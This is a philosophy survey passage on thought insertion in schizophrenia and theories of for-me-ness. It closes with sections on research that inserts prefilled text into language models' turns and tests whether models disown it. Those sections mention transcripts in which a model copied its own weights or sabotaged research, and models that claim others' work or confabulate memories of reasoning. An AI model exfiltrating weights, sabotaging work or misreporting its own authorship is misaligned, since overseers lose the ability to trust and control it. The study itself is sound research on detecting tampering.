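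This argument gives little support to the claim that *inserted* thoughts have for-me-ness. The argument is that people who reflect on their experiences recognise them as their own, and that an earlier awareness must have made this possible. Mellor's patient reflects on *T* but doesn't recognise it as their own, as we would expect if the earlier awareness had been missing. Zahavi therefore needs a separate reason for thinking that *T* has for-me-ness.

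### What the complaint presupposes

He and two colleagues at the University of Copenhagen supply one. Henriksen, Parnas and Zahavi (2019), in *Thought insertion and disturbed for-me-ness (minimal selfhood) in schizophrenia*, start from what patients are complaining about. Their reply can be set out as follows:

1. The patient complains that someone else's thoughts are present in the patient's own mind.
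2. This is what makes the thoughts so disturbing. If Andrews's thoughts had stayed in Andrews's head, they would have troubled nobody.
3. So the thoughts appear to the patient, and they appear in a way that they can't appear to anyone else. Nobody else in the room can inspect them as one might inspect a chair.
4. For a thought to appear to someone in this way is for it to have for-me-ness.
5. So inserted thoughts have for-me-ness.

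They express the conclusion using the philosopher Miri Albahari's distinction between personal and perspectival ownership. Personal ownership involves identifying oneself as the owner of a thought, while perspectival ownership requires only that the thought appear to the person who has it in a way that it can't appear to others. Patients deny personal ownership of inserted thoughts, but their complaints about these thoughts show that they have perspectival ownership of them.

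This is a good reply to Metzinger and Lane. It shows that "not mine" doesn't mean "not present to me", since the patient would have had nothing to report if *T* had not been present to them. The third step needs care, however, because privacy isn't enough for for-me-ness. My unconscious beliefs aren't open to public inspection as a chair is, but nobody thinks they have for-me-ness. The third step should rely instead on the fact that the patient is aware of *T* and can report it without inference.

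But everyone in the dispute who thinks that *T* is conscious already accepts this. (Alexandre Billon denies that inserted thoughts are phenomenally conscious.) If for-me-ness requires no more, no report of thought insertion could count against it, since anyone who reports a conscious thought from their own awareness shows that it was present to them. Guillot suspects that the universality of for-me-ness might be a conceptual truth for much the same reason. The psychiatric evidence then couldn't refute the thesis, but it couldn't support it either. Zahavi and Kriegel were making a claim about what experience is like, and the patient's complaint doesn't show that this claim is right.

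### Taking patients at their word

Henriksen and colleagues also reject the assumption that "not mine" describes the experience literally. Billon had proposed that any theory must accept that if a patient says a thought isn't his, the thought isn't "subjective". Henriksen and colleagues counter with the case of a woman who firmly denied hearing voices. She did hear them, and described them vividly, but she thought "hearing voices" was the wrong description because she was sure they belonged to real people on the other side of the globe. A clinician who took her denial at face value would have missed the hallucination.

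One man with schizophrenia said no when an interviewer asked whether alien thoughts were ever inserted into his head. Further questions showed that he did have alien thoughts, but they were simply there and didn't enter from anywhere. A woman had thoughts about death that she described as "not my own thoughts". She spoke of someone giving them to her, but she could never work out who. Both patients fit the clinical category of thought insertion just as well as Mellor's patient, who describes thoughts coming in and names their sender. Henriksen and colleagues complain that philosophers have built theories on two much-repeated quotations, from Mellor's patient and Frith's, and have mistaken details of those cases for features of the symptom. They add that patients rarely say, as Mellor's does, that no other thoughts are present.

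The warning also applies to their own argument, which relies on patients saying that the thoughts come into *their* minds. If "not mine" might not mean what it appears to mean, the same is true of "my mind". They can avoid this difficulty by relying on the fact that patients report the thoughts at all, rather than on how patients word the reports. But that fact supports only the thin kind of for-me-ness that any conscious thought would have.

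### Disturbed but not absent

Henriksen and colleagues think that schizophrenia alters for-me-ness without eliminating it. They reject the view that for-me-ness is too basic for illness to affect, which would make consciousness like an artichoke with damaged outer leaves and an untouched heart. They prefer to compare it to water mixed with red fruit syrup, which colours all of the water but doesn't stop it from being water.

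They support this with three reports of a distorted first-person perspective. One patient said that he or she looked out "from a retracted point" and could see the skull at the edge of the visual field. Another saw his thoughts as images or subtitles and compared this to watching television from two metres away. A third described two "I"s, one of which took part in conversations while the other watched from outside and told it what to say. None of these is a report of thought insertion, but Henriksen and colleagues think that inserted thoughts grow out of experiences of this kind. In simplified form, they describe four stages:

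1. The patient feels a distance from their own thoughts.
2. Certain thoughts seem not to come from the patient.
3. The patient becomes more and more convinced that these thoughts are not the patient's own.
4. The patient believes that someone or something else is generating them.

On this view, the claim "not mine" may follow years of milder estrangement, which the patient first described with an "as if" and then without one. Researchers using a long interview, the Examination of Anomalous Self-Experience, have found that such experiences cluster in schizophrenia and related disorders, often before any psychosis begins.

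The finding supports the first stage better than the rest, because it shows that estrangement is common in people with schizophrenia but not that it turns into thought insertion. Some patients with mood disorders also have thought insertion. If the underlying estrangement is specific to the schizophrenia spectrum, those patients must have come to disown their thoughts in some other way. Like Hoerl's and Maiese's proposals, an account based on pervasive estrangement leaves unclear why patients disown only some of their thoughts.

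### Can a universal feature be disturbed?

Jasper Feyaerts, Barnaby Nelson and Louis Sass object that a feature can't be both universal to experience and disturbed in one illness. Stated that simply, the objection is unconvincing. Every living body has a temperature, and in a fever that temperature is abnormal. Similarly, every experience might have for-me-ness, while some have it in an abnormal form.

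The difficulty comes from how philosophers have defined for-me-ness. Kriegel introduces it as whatever stays the same across all experiences while their other qualities vary. But if for-me-ness is what a patient's experience and mine have in common, it can't also be where they differ. Guillot's definition has the same result, since R₁ either holds or doesn't. The man who reads his thoughts like subtitles is still the only person who can read them, and Henriksen and colleagues themselves say that this asymmetry between the patient and everyone else is preserved. So it is hard to see how the patient's awareness of *T*, considered only as awareness that nobody else has, could be impaired.

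Henriksen and colleagues identify what has changed by quoting William James, who wrote in 1890 that our own present thoughts have a "warmth and intimacy". They say the patient's thoughts have lost this. But Zahavi, in a 2014 book that he quotes in his reply to Guillot, had assigned warmth and intimacy to a second, "more robust" sense of for-me-ness. He wrote that for-me-ness in the minimal sense survives in all the cases he had discussed, while in the robust sense it can be disturbed and perhaps even completely absent. That position, which is very close to Guillot's, avoids the objection because the feature that is disturbed is not the one that is universal. By 2019 he and his colleagues were claiming that the disturbance also affects perspectival ownership, and this further claim makes them vulnerable to the objection.

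They could defend it by treating for-me-ness like colour. Every visible surface has some colour, though no single shade is common to them all. Kriegel already thinks of for-me-ness as a general feature with specific versions, such as the bluish way it is like something for me to look at the sky. An estranged way of being for someone could be another version. This defence is consistent and preserves the syrup comparison.

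If warmth and intimacy belong only to the usual version of for-me-ness, however, they are not part of for-me-ness itself. A critic can then say that the same patient has intact for-me-ness but has lost warmth, or mineness in Guillot's sense. Zahavi and Kriegel had even allowed that patients might lack nothing and instead have an added feeling of alienation. It is difficult to imagine a report that would favour "disturbed for-me-ness" over "intact for-me-ness with added alienation". Henriksen and colleagues' position is consistent, but so far they have given a reason to think that the estrangement is profound, not to locate it in the one feature that all experiences share.

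### Whether anyone feels it

In *Phenomenally Mine*, Robert Howell and Brad Thompson (2016) doubt that even healthy people's experience has for-me-ness. They say for-me-ness would have to contribute something to what experience is like and also in some way present or refer to the self. They ask the reader to imagine a faint hum in the background of every experience. The hum would contribute to what experience is like, but nothing about it would make it a sense of *me* rather than, for example, a sense of *now*.

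The comparison with "now" also weakens the argument from how easily people report their experiences. Whenever I consider an experience I am having, I can tell that it is happening now without needing a feeling of nowness. Similarly, I might always be able to tell that an experience is mine without a feeling that marks it as mine. Howell and Thompson accept that people have special access to their own experiences but deny that people have to feel this access.

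Zahavi finds this odd. He asks whether there isn't an obvious difference in experience between feeling joyful and seeing joy in someone else's face. There is, but it doesn't support his position, because seeing your joy is also my experience and so, on his own view, has for-me-ness as well. The contrast is between a feeling of joy and the sight of a face, so it can't reveal a feature that both experiences have.

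Howell and Thompson observe that Zahavi and Kriegel can't use thought insertion to show that people feel for-me-ness, because they defend their view against this apparent counterexample by insisting that for-me-ness is present there too. The obvious way to show that people feel something is to find a case where the feeling is absent, as one notices the noise of a refrigerator when it stops. Thought insertion looks like such a case, and it might otherwise have been their best evidence.

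Metzinger or Guillot could still use thought insertion as evidence for a felt sense of ownership. Howell and Thompson take the suggestion seriously, because they agree that a missing sense of agency isn't enough by itself to explain the symptom. A parent's unwanted thought that something has happened to their child, like a tune in the head, doesn't seem to be anyone else's. If inserted thoughts lack something that this thought has, a felt sense of ownership is a natural candidate.

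Howell and Thompson's reply, like Parrott's account, compares thought insertion with the Capgras delusion. People who take their brother for an impostor seem to have lost the warm response that his face used to produce. That response helped them to accept him as their brother without representing him *as* their brother. Inserted thoughts may likewise lack something that normally leads people to treat a thought as theirs but isn't itself about the self. One example would be the link between a thought and whatever prompted it, which Martin and Pacherie think has failed. Howell and Thompson add that a reasoning bias might explain why some people conclude from the thought's oddity that it is someone else's, while others disregard the oddity.

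Their own proposal, taken from Jean-Paul Sartre, is that reflection produces mineness. A tennis player returning a serve is absorbed in the ball, and the question of whose experiences these are doesn't arise. If the player stops to reflect, they claim the experience as their own on the basis of firm beliefs, such as that every experience belongs to somebody and that no experience belongs to two people. Concluding that the sense of ownership was there during the rally would be like thinking that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever one opens the door.

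Applied to thought insertion, this implies that *T* and the thought about the garden needn't have differed in mineness when they first occurred. The patient reflected on both and could claim only one. This account fits the man in Allison-Bolger's material, who found the thought "pretty normal" as it came in and decided afterwards that it wasn't his. It fits much less well with the patient who could identify the exact point at which a thought entered his head, unless something other than missing mineness made the thought strange from the start. Howell and Thompson can accept that, since they think several familiar things contribute to a person's sense of self, including a readiness to act, emotional responses and a background awareness of the body.

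### Do ordinary thoughts have mineness?

Guillot's description of thought insertion requires most ordinary thoughts to have mineness. If most of them lack it too, its absence can't be what makes *T* seem alien. Zahavi suspects that people have mineness in Guillot's sense quite rarely, mainly when they reflect. When he runs for a bus, he is aware of the bus and not of his experiences as his own, but he doesn't take them to be anyone else's.

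*Against an Epistemic Argument for Mineness* calls the view that Guillot needs "typicalism". This is the view that all ordinary experiences have mineness, and it falls between the views that all experiences have it and that none do. One argument for typicalism is that patients report the absence of mineness, so the rest of us must have it, but Wu's caution about such reports applies here. Guillot argues more directly that when I feel a cat's silky fur, the experience by itself gives me good reason to judge both that the fur is silky and that the experience is mine. The feeling of silkiness supports the first judgement. Guillot infers that something within the experience also supports the second, and that this is my awareness of the experience as my own.

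Guillot supports the inference with an imaginary patient with blindsight, a condition in which people respond correctly to things in a part of the visual field where they have no visual experience. This patient has learned to form beliefs about objects there, but could only *infer* that some sort of seeing must be going on, whereas a sighted person needs no inference to know that they see. Since the two differ only in that one has visual experience, Guillot concludes that the experience must supply the sighted person's reason for believing that they see.

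*Against an Epistemic Argument for Mineness* replies that the two judgements about the cat are less similar than they look. I am aware of the fur through touch, and I am probably attending to it. Mineness would have to be a non-perceptual awareness that I have without attending to the experience. Even if my awareness of the silkiness explains why I may judge that the fur is silky, it doesn't follow that an unattended awareness of ownership explains why I may judge that the experience is mine. The blindsight case has a similar gap. It suggests that having an experience matters to what I can know about it, but the experience might give me my reason simply because I am having it.

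Thought insertion makes this alternative more pressing. The patient knows that *T* is going through their mind as directly as anyone knows their own thoughts. If this knowledge alone gives the patient good reason to judge "I am thinking *T*", people's reasons for claiming their thoughts don't depend on mineness, and Guillot's direct argument for typicalism fails. She could hold that the patient has no such reason, because *T* lacks the mineness that would provide it. But then a patient who declines to claim *T* isn't ignoring anything in the experience, and the only unreasonable step is from "this doesn't seem to be mine" to "it is Eamonn Andrews's".

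## Whether an inserted thought is a conscious thought at all

Zahavi, Guillot, Gallagher, Campbell and Coliva all take an inserted thought to be one of the patient's conscious thoughts. Billon denies this in *Does consciousness entail subjectivity?* (2011). On his view, patients are aware of their inserted thoughts much as one is aware of a sentence on a page, but there is nothing it is like to have the thoughts themselves.

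Billon reaches this conclusion by trying to keep two claims that seem to conflict. The first, which he calls the Cartesian principle, is that a conscious thought always appears to the person who has it as their own. The second, which Henriksen and colleagues rejected, is that if a patient says a present thought isn't his, it doesn't appear to him as his. People can normally tell whether a thought appears to them as their own, and Billon knows of no evidence that patients are worse at it. He also objects to how agency theorists translate the reports, asking who would ever say "it isn't mine" to mean "it's mine, but I didn't produce it".

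If inserted thoughts are conscious, the two claims contradict each other, so Billon gives up the assumption that they are conscious. (Anyone who follows Guillot in separating for-me-ness from mineness has another way out, since they can accept that *T* is conscious and reject the Cartesian principle.)

### A picture one can't put down

Billon first explains how a thought could seem to be in me without seeming mine. My thoughts, unlike a chair, seem to be in me because I don't have to go anywhere to find them and can't get away from them by leaving the room. The same is true of tinnitus, a ringing in the ears with no outside source, but nobody takes the ringing for one of their thoughts.

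He then distinguishes two senses of "conscious". A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it. A person has *reflexive awareness* of a state if they are aware of it and can report it. The two usually occur together, but the patient's report shows only reflexive awareness, and the Cartesian principle concerns only phenomenal consciousness. If the patient is reflexively aware of *T* but *T* is not phenomenally conscious, both of Billon's claims are true.

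He illustrates this by comparing seeing a red apple with looking at a picture of one. When I attend to my experience of the apple, I am aware of the apple and also aware that the experience is mine. When I attend to the picture, I am still aware of an apple, but I am also aware that the picture is not one of my conscious states. An inserted thought would be like a picture that I couldn't put down. There would be something it was like to be aware of the thought, but that feature would belong to my awareness and not to the thought itself.

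Billon can also explain why the thought seems to be another person's. A thought needs a thinker, so if it doesn't appear to be mine, it appears to be somebody else's. He points out that agency theorists can't argue this way, because an event that I didn't cause may have been caused by nobody. This is an advantage of his account, since Gallagher and Frith had a lot of trouble explaining why a thought that doesn't seem to be mine should seem to be somebody else's.

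The direct evidence is more limited. Billon relies on patients' comparisons of inserted thoughts with things that have no experience of their own, such as pictures on a screen, a piece of information or other people's wavelengths. But one of these patients, a man in Allison-Bolger's material who compared his thought to information, at first spoke as though he was thinking it himself. Billon accepts that his hypothesis needs to be tested with controlled interviews.

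Interviews may not resolve another difficulty for Billon's account. When Frith's patient is aware of "Kill God", those words are consciously present to him. Billon has to say that the conscious state is a second state, directed at an unconscious thought with the same content. But the patient reports only one thought, and it is hard to see what he could say to show that there were two.

### Two ways to save the principle

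Billon and Kriegel, in *Jaspers' Dilemma*, turn this into a general defence of the claim that every phenomenally conscious state appears to its subject as their own. They consider three conditions that seem to refute it. Besides thought insertion, there is somatoparaphrenia, in which people believe that one of their limbs belongs to someone else, and depersonalization, in which people feel detached from their own minds and bodies but have no delusions. The argument they want to answer goes as follows:

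1. Some patients report states that don't feel like theirs.
2. To make sense of these reports, we must suppose that the states are conscious but don't appear to the patients as their own.
3. We should make sense of the reports, since many of these patients are otherwise rational.
4. So some conscious states don't appear to their subjects as their own.

Somatoparaphrenia is the easiest case. One woman felt touches on a hand she believed was her niece's, and said her niece kept forgetting it on the bed. Billon and Kriegel point out that she located the feeling in another person's hand but never said the *feeling* was another person's. Similarly, people can feel the ground at the tip of a cane without thinking that the cane feels it.

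For the other two conditions, Billon and Kriegel reject step 2, and they offer two ways to do so. According to the added-feeling defence, the thought appears to the patient as their own, like any other thought, but comes with an extra feeling of alienation. According to Billon's unconsciousness defence, the thought isn't phenomenally conscious. Billon and Kriegel illustrate this second defence with a scientist who secretly implants a device that scans your unconscious states and expresses them as an inner voice. You meet someone you have reason to detest, and the voice says "Oh! I hate him!" You hear the voice consciously, but you don't consciously feel the hatred. Even if you knew the hatred was yours, you would probably not experience it that way.

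The unconsciousness defence works best for depersonalization. In 1895, two French psychiatrists described a patient who spoke of being conscious "on one side" of being unconscious on the other. Another patient felt "like a zombie". Billon and Kriegel concede that no patient they know of calls an inserted thought unconscious. They argue that patients can't be expected to know distinctions that philosophers have only just begun to draw carefully, but the 1895 patient reported being unconscious without the help of those distinctions.

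Depersonalization also raises a problem for Billon's account of why patients attribute their thoughts to someone else. If a lack of phenomenal character were enough to make a thought seem like another person's, and people naturally believed how things seemed, depersonalized people should believe it too. They say only that it is *as if* their thoughts weren't theirs. Billon could answer that depersonalization dulls a person's whole experience, so no single thought stands out, whereas in thought insertion a few thoughts without phenomenal character occur among normal ones. That is plausible, but the explanation would then depend partly on the contrast with the surrounding thoughts.

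### Could any report refute it?

A defender who can choose between these two responses may seem able to answer any counterexample. If a patient insists that a state isn't theirs, the defender can call it unconscious. If the state is plainly conscious, the defender can say that it did appear to the patient as theirs, but with something added.

Letheby (2020) presses this objection in *Being for no-one*. He is undecided about thought insertion and thinks a reasonable person could accept or reject Billon and Kriegel's account of it, so he turns to DMT and 5-MeO-DMT, fast-acting psychedelics that sometimes make people feel that their self has vanished. A volunteer injected with DMT described a bright yellow-white light and ecstasy, but no body, thought or self. The writer Michael Pollan reported that on 5-MeO-DMT his "I" had gone but terror remained. Neither described anything like being a zombie.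 Letheby argues that the only reason to call these experiences unconscious would be a prior conviction that consciousness requires a sense of self.

He poses a dilemma for anyone who replies that the experiences still had for-me-ness. If for-me-ness is something people feel, it is hard to imagine a clearer case of its absence, and a thesis compatible with even this case may be unfalsifiable. If for-me-ness means only that one person has special access to the experience, it isn't the felt feature that Zahavi and Kriegel said they were defending.

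The drug reports are less clear than this requires. The volunteer also said "I was consumed by it and became part of it", which could describe a self that has spread to fill everything rather than one that has disappeared. Letheby prefers the reading on which the self disappears but admits that it is hard to choose between the two. He adds that brain scans link such reports to changes in networks that other research connects with the sense of self. This makes it less likely that people invent the experience afterwards, but we would expect such changes on either reading.

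His objection does show that Billon and Kriegel would have to avoid making the principle unfalsifiable. According to the added-feeling defence, *T* has everything an ordinary thought has and more, whereas according to the unconsciousness defence it has no feel at all. Each could therefore turn out to be false. If patients described their inserted thoughts, soon after having them, as just as vivid as their own, that would count against the unconsciousness defence. If they also noticed nothing strange about the thoughts except that they weren't theirs, the added-feeling defence would have little support left. The principle becomes unfalsifiable only if its defenders ignore such evidence or switch defences just to save it.

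The man Allison-Bolger describes noticed little strange about his thought at first. His case comes close to this test, but the thought may have appeared to him as his own until he reflected on it.

### Does the account still describe a loss of agency?

Gallagher and Trigg reply that even if Billon is right, the patient's problem is a loss of the sense of agency. They argue that if the patient comes upon *T* as a reader comes upon a sentence in a book, the patient finds a meaning there without having done the thinking that produced it.

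They are right that Billon's patient lacks a sense of agency, but Billon can treat this as a consequence of a disorder of ownership. He suggests that the sense of agency may just be the sense of owning the intention behind an action, in which case a disorder of ownership could produce a disorder of agency. The tune in the head also favours him. It seems mine even though I have no sense of producing it, and Billon can explain this because there is something it is like to have it running through my mind. To explain the same case, Gallagher has to add that I could in some way feel the tune coming. Billon objects that this assumes, without argument, that an ordinary unbidden thought can never take someone completely by surprise.

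### What Billon's view would save

The argument against universal for-me-ness assumes that *T* is one of the patient's conscious experiences. If Billon is right, that premise is false and the argument fails. But Henriksen and colleagues would also have to give up their reply to it. They inferred that *T* has for-me-ness from the fact that it is present to the patient as it is to nobody else. On Billon's account, only the patient's *awareness* of *T* has for-me-ness, as my awareness of a sentence does when I read it.

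Whether Billon's account threatens the immunity thesis depends on what counts as introspection. Billon uses the word for the access people have to their conscious states. In that sense the patient doesn't introspect *T*, so the thesis doesn't cover the patient's mistake. But Billon also says that if I were aware of a thought only reflexively, I could imagine that it belonged to someone else and that a surgeon had linked our brains. My grounds would then support "someone is thinking this" but leave open who, which is what Pryor's test is meant to detect. If reflexive awareness counts as introspection, Billon has described how the immunity thesis could be false.

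The patient apparently relies only on awareness of the inserted thought, *T*, which seems to bring the case under the immunity thesis. A defender can respond by restricting the thesis to phenomenally conscious states. This weakens the thesis only a little, because pains and ordinary conscious thoughts were always the main examples, and on Billon's account these appear to people as their own in a way that inserted thoughts don't. But the defence then depends on Billon's claim that *T* is unconscious, which is the part of his view with the least evidence.

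### Receiving a thought instead of thinking it

Ratcliffe and Wilkinson also compare inserted thoughts with written words, but they don't think anything unconscious is involved. They distinguish an act of thinking from its content, which is what the person thinks. When Andrews flashes his thoughts on to the patient's mind, the patient might be experiencing Andrews's *thinking*, or only *what* Andrews thought. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson argue that the well-known quotations fit both readings, and they prefer the second. On their view, the patient has a conscious experience somewhere between thinking and perceiving. Its content is the kind thoughts usually have, but it seems to come from elsewhere, like someone else's remark.

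This gives them a simple account of ownership. When I look at a chair, the experience is mine even if the chair isn't. If someone says "I hate you", the experience of hearing it is mine, but I didn't produce the words. Similarly, the patient owns the experience of being presented with *T* and disowns only *T* itself.

Their evidence comes from an online questionnaire about voices that they and their colleagues ran in 2013. Some respondents described a single experience both as a voice and as a thought that wasn't theirs, and one placed it "at some kind of border between thinking and hearing". Several compared it to telepathy, and another to reading a book in the narrator's voice while knowing that the voice isn't one's own. These descriptions fit the proposal well. But of the fourteen people the paper quotes, only three had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. And because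 the questionnaire asked about voices and similar experiences, it may have missed people whose inserted thoughts are nothing like voices.

Ratcliffe and Wilkinson suggest that anxiety may cause such experiences in some cases. Thoughts often take shape gradually. At an airport, I might feel uneasy, then realise that I have forgotten something, and only then think that I have left my passport at home. Suppose the thought taking shape was that I am worthless and everyone is laughing at me. I might dread it before it was complete and feel helpless to stop it, as if I were reading an abusive letter and couldn't look away. People usually dread things other than their own thoughts, so the thought would seem to be something I was confronting.

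Gallagher thinks anxiety interrupts anticipation, whereas Ratcliffe and Wilkinson think the patient anticipates the thought all too well. They cite Nayani and David's survey, in which 38% of people who heard voices said they could start one. This is hard to explain if voices occur because anticipation fails. Their proposal fits insults and accusations much better than the thought about buying bananas that one man disowned, but they don't claim it covers every case.

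If this account of the type of experience is right, patients are mistaken about what kind of state they are in. The immunity thesis allows such mistakes, as when someone mistakes a sensation of cold for one of pain. *T* would not be a counterexample to universal for-me-ness either, because the experience of receiving it seems to the patient to be their own. Only its content seems foreign, as the content of someone else's remark does.

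Ratcliffe and Wilkinson don't commit themselves to a definition of thinking, and whether the patient has made a mistake depends on the definition. If a state counts as thinking because of what it is like to be in it, the patient isn't thinking *T*, and nobody has misidentified its thinker. If it counts as thinking because of the brain process that produces it, the patient may be thinking *T* while seeming to receive it, and is then wrong to deny being its thinker. A defender of the immunity thesis could say that the patient is judging where a message came from, as one judges who is speaking on the telephone, and that the thesis never covered such judgements. But words heard on the telephone come from outside the listener's mind, whereas the patient is aware only of a state of their own.

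Patients who both hear voices and have inserted thoughts could provide the most useful evidence. If they said that receiving a message was nothing like having an inserted thought, and that the inserted thought was like ordinary thinking in every respect except whose it was, Ratcliffe and Wilkinson would be wrong about those patients. The anxiety explanation needs a separate test. If treatment relieved a patient's dread but the thoughts seemed just as foreign as before, anxiety could hardly be keeping them foreign, though the patient might still be receiving them rather than thinking them.

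## Whether language models say that inserted text is theirs

Researchers can insert text where a language model's own words would normally go, ask the model whose it is, and compare the answer with a record of who wrote it. This is closer to thought insertion than experiments on people have come. Those experiments have relied on suggestion, sham scanners and robots, because nobody can put a thought into a person's mind and then check whether the person disowns it.

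A chat model such as Claude or GPT writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it works from the whole conversation so far, including its earlier answers and the unfinished one. Researchers call this text the model's context. Labels in the context mark each turn as the user's or the model's, so any text in the model's turn looks like something the model wrote, even if someone else wrote it. A *prefill* is text that someone else places in the model's turn. If a developer starts the turn with "I prefer coffee because", the model will usually just finish the sentence.

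### A test with trivial preferences

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell such insertions from text they generated themselves in the same conversation. They used 1,527 questions about harmless choices, such as between a ceramic mug and a glass tumbler, because a model that refuses to finish a sentence about wanting to take over the world may be rejecting the sentence's content without registering that someone else wrote it. They put each question to the model in seven wordings and kept only those on which it chose the same option every time. This left 652 questions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A "preference" here means only a consistent choice of this kind.

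They inserted text in three places:

1. In the reasoning that comes before an answer, they inserted a few sentences leaning towards one option and stopped in the middle of a sentence.
2. At the start of the answer itself, they inserted about 25 words in favour of one option, and again stopped in the middle of a sentence.
3. In an earlier turn, they inserted a complete answer. The user then asked what the model would choose if it had to give one final answer.

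The tested model had written these passages itself, in response to separate requests that specified which option to support. Some supported its usual choice and others opposed it.

Wang and colleagues then asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else, and it had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They also recorded whether its response had moved away from the option the insertion favoured. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5 when the insertion opposed its usual choice.

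| Place of the insertion | Answered "not me" | Answered "not me" but kept to the inserted option | Answered "me" but moved away from the inserted option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never answered "not me" when nobody had inserted anything, so its "not me" answers were not random guesses. But it claimed about two-thirds of the inserted passages as its own in the first two conditions and nine-tenths in the third.

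The last two columns show how often the two measures disagreed, and together they add up to between 32% and 40% of trials. In one such trial, Opus 4.5 usually preferred a wildflower garden to a manicured lawn, and the researchers inserted an earlier answer praising the lawn. The model switched to the wildflowers and supplied a motive for the inserted answer, saying "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." Asked later whether anyone had inserted text, it answered "me". A model's return to its usual choice is therefore poor evidence that it has identified the insertion as someone else's. Across the eight models in this part of the study, the two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

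The models also differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "not me" to 89% of opposed insertions in its reasoning and 66% of those at the start of its answer, with a few false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 hardly ever answered "not me".

### What makes a model answer "not me"

Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the insertions while keeping the same arguments. This multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would answer "not me" by nearly five, but had little effect on whether it returned to its usual choice. Insertions that opposed that choice multiplied the odds of a return by about 32, and the odds of "not me" by less than two. For the Claude models, then, "not me" answers depended mainly on the text's wording, while the return depended mainly on its content. But rephrasing made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash's "not me" answers.

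In a more extreme version, the researchers had a model rewrite the insertions in the style of a pirate. Opus 4.5 disowned 93% of these, while DeepSeek V3 claimed nearly all of them. The researchers warn that the style may lead a model to role-play, which makes the figures hard to compare with the others. Still, DeepSeek V3's answers suggest that some models answer "me" almost regardless of what the text is like.

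The two measures diverged further on moral questions. When an insertion in its reasoning opposed its usual answer to questions about ethics or its own conduct, Opus 4.5 moved away from it 87% of the time, compared with 49% for trivial choices. But its ability to tell inserted reasoning from its own fell almost to chance. In one trial, the researchers inserted an earlier answer condemning someone for waking a niece to get her ready for school. Opus 4.5 reversed the verdict and attributed the first answer to "overthinking", treating it as its own mistake.

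Wang and colleagues usually mentioned in their question that someone might have tampered with the conversation. Opus 4.5 did worse when they asked only whether it had written every word, and much better when they let it reason before answering. They scored these comparisons by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of insertions a model disowns and the share of its own text it claims, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. For opposed insertions in the reasoning, Opus 4.5's score rose from 72% to 96% when it could reason before answering.

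Asking a model whether text is its own can also suggest an answer, as a psychiatrist's question can. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the instructions told a Llama model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its response, and asked whether the opening felt like its own voice or someone else's. An answer of "not me" shows that the model can use the suggestion, but not that it would have raised the possibility itself.

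When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it explained its answer, and another model sorted 2,322 of these explanations by the clues they mentioned. For insertions in the reasoning, 97% mentioned an odd structure, mainly a visible marker that opens a block of reasoning. Opus 4.5 rarely writes this marker when answering a casual question, but the researchers had to include it because they couldn't insert text into the model's hidden reasoning. Much of the high score in this condition may therefore come from the marker rather than the inserted sentences.

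However, the reasons a model gives for disowning text may not be the real ones. In one explanation, Opus 4.5 disowned a passage preferring chewy gummies, saying it has no experience of taste. Yet when nothing had been inserted, it chose the ceramic mug partly for "the way it feels in your hands". By the same standard, it should have disowned that answer too. Finding out what produces "me" or "not me" requires looking inside the model.

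### Successful work and stray formatting

Questions about mugs and gardens are easy to control but unlike most of what models do. Wang and colleagues also used long transcripts in which a model acts on a user's behalf. In some of these, the model copied its own weights without permission or sabotaged research. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of such transcripts. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really done these things, so they couldn't tell how often it would disown its own misconduct, or whether it had really done much better than on trivial choices.

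In a comparison using ordinary work, six models attempted problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks, and the researchers then showed each model its own transcripts and those of others. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made, ending with a test that passed. It answered "me" and added, "I remember the whole thinking process," though it had no such process to remember. A model that is good at the task and credits itself with good work will often be right about authorship, even if it cannot tell its own work from anyone else's.

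Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake, answering "not me" to nearly all the programming transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. A test that used only other models' work would have made it seem almost perfect at detecting insertions. Its balanced accuracy on programming work rose from 54% with the basic question to 86% with one that explained how prefilling works and listed signs to look for.

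No model did well on every kind of transcript. With the basic wording, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on programming work and 52% on ordinary chat, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. Which of these two models ranked higher therefore depended on the kind of transcript tested.

Some transcripts also contained unintended clues. The researchers' testing software had added a tag with a coded message number to answers by GPT-5.2. The tags were invisible on screen, but the models received them. Opus 4.5 cited a tag when it correctly answered "not me", explaining that it would not put hidden tracking data in its responses. When the researchers removed the tags, Opus 4.5's attribution rate fell from 34% to 10% on chat transcripts and rose slightly on programming transcripts.

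To give every model the same material, the researchers took 198 existing conversations and replaced one of the assistant's turns in each with text from another source. They then asked 14 models how likely it was that a given turn came from somewhere else. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models did worse than guessing. The conversations came from public collections, so the tested model had usually written neither version. The experiment therefore shows how well models notice a turn that doesn't match its surroundings, which they could do without recognising anything as their own.

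When the researchers asked models to continue these conversations, without asking about tampering, fewer than 1% of responses from any model mentioned it. In a conversation about a Holocaust denier, one turn was about an unrelated piece of software. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of an insertion at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it carried on as though the turn weren't there. In one of the rare exceptions, Opus 4.5 responded to an insertion in which the assistant boasted of committing fraud by saying that the earlier responses "are not things I would actually say".

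### Recognising one's own writing

Earlier studies asked whether a model can pick out its own writing when it is presented as someone's text to judge, outside the model's own turn. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested models that are now several generations old. A little extra training on examples made the models good at recognising their own summaries, and the better a model recognised them, the more it favoured them when judging quality. They suggested that models prefer their own writing because they recognise it, and they checked for other explanations of the correlation. But the SWE-bench results give some reason to ask whether models also claim writing as their own because they rate it highly.

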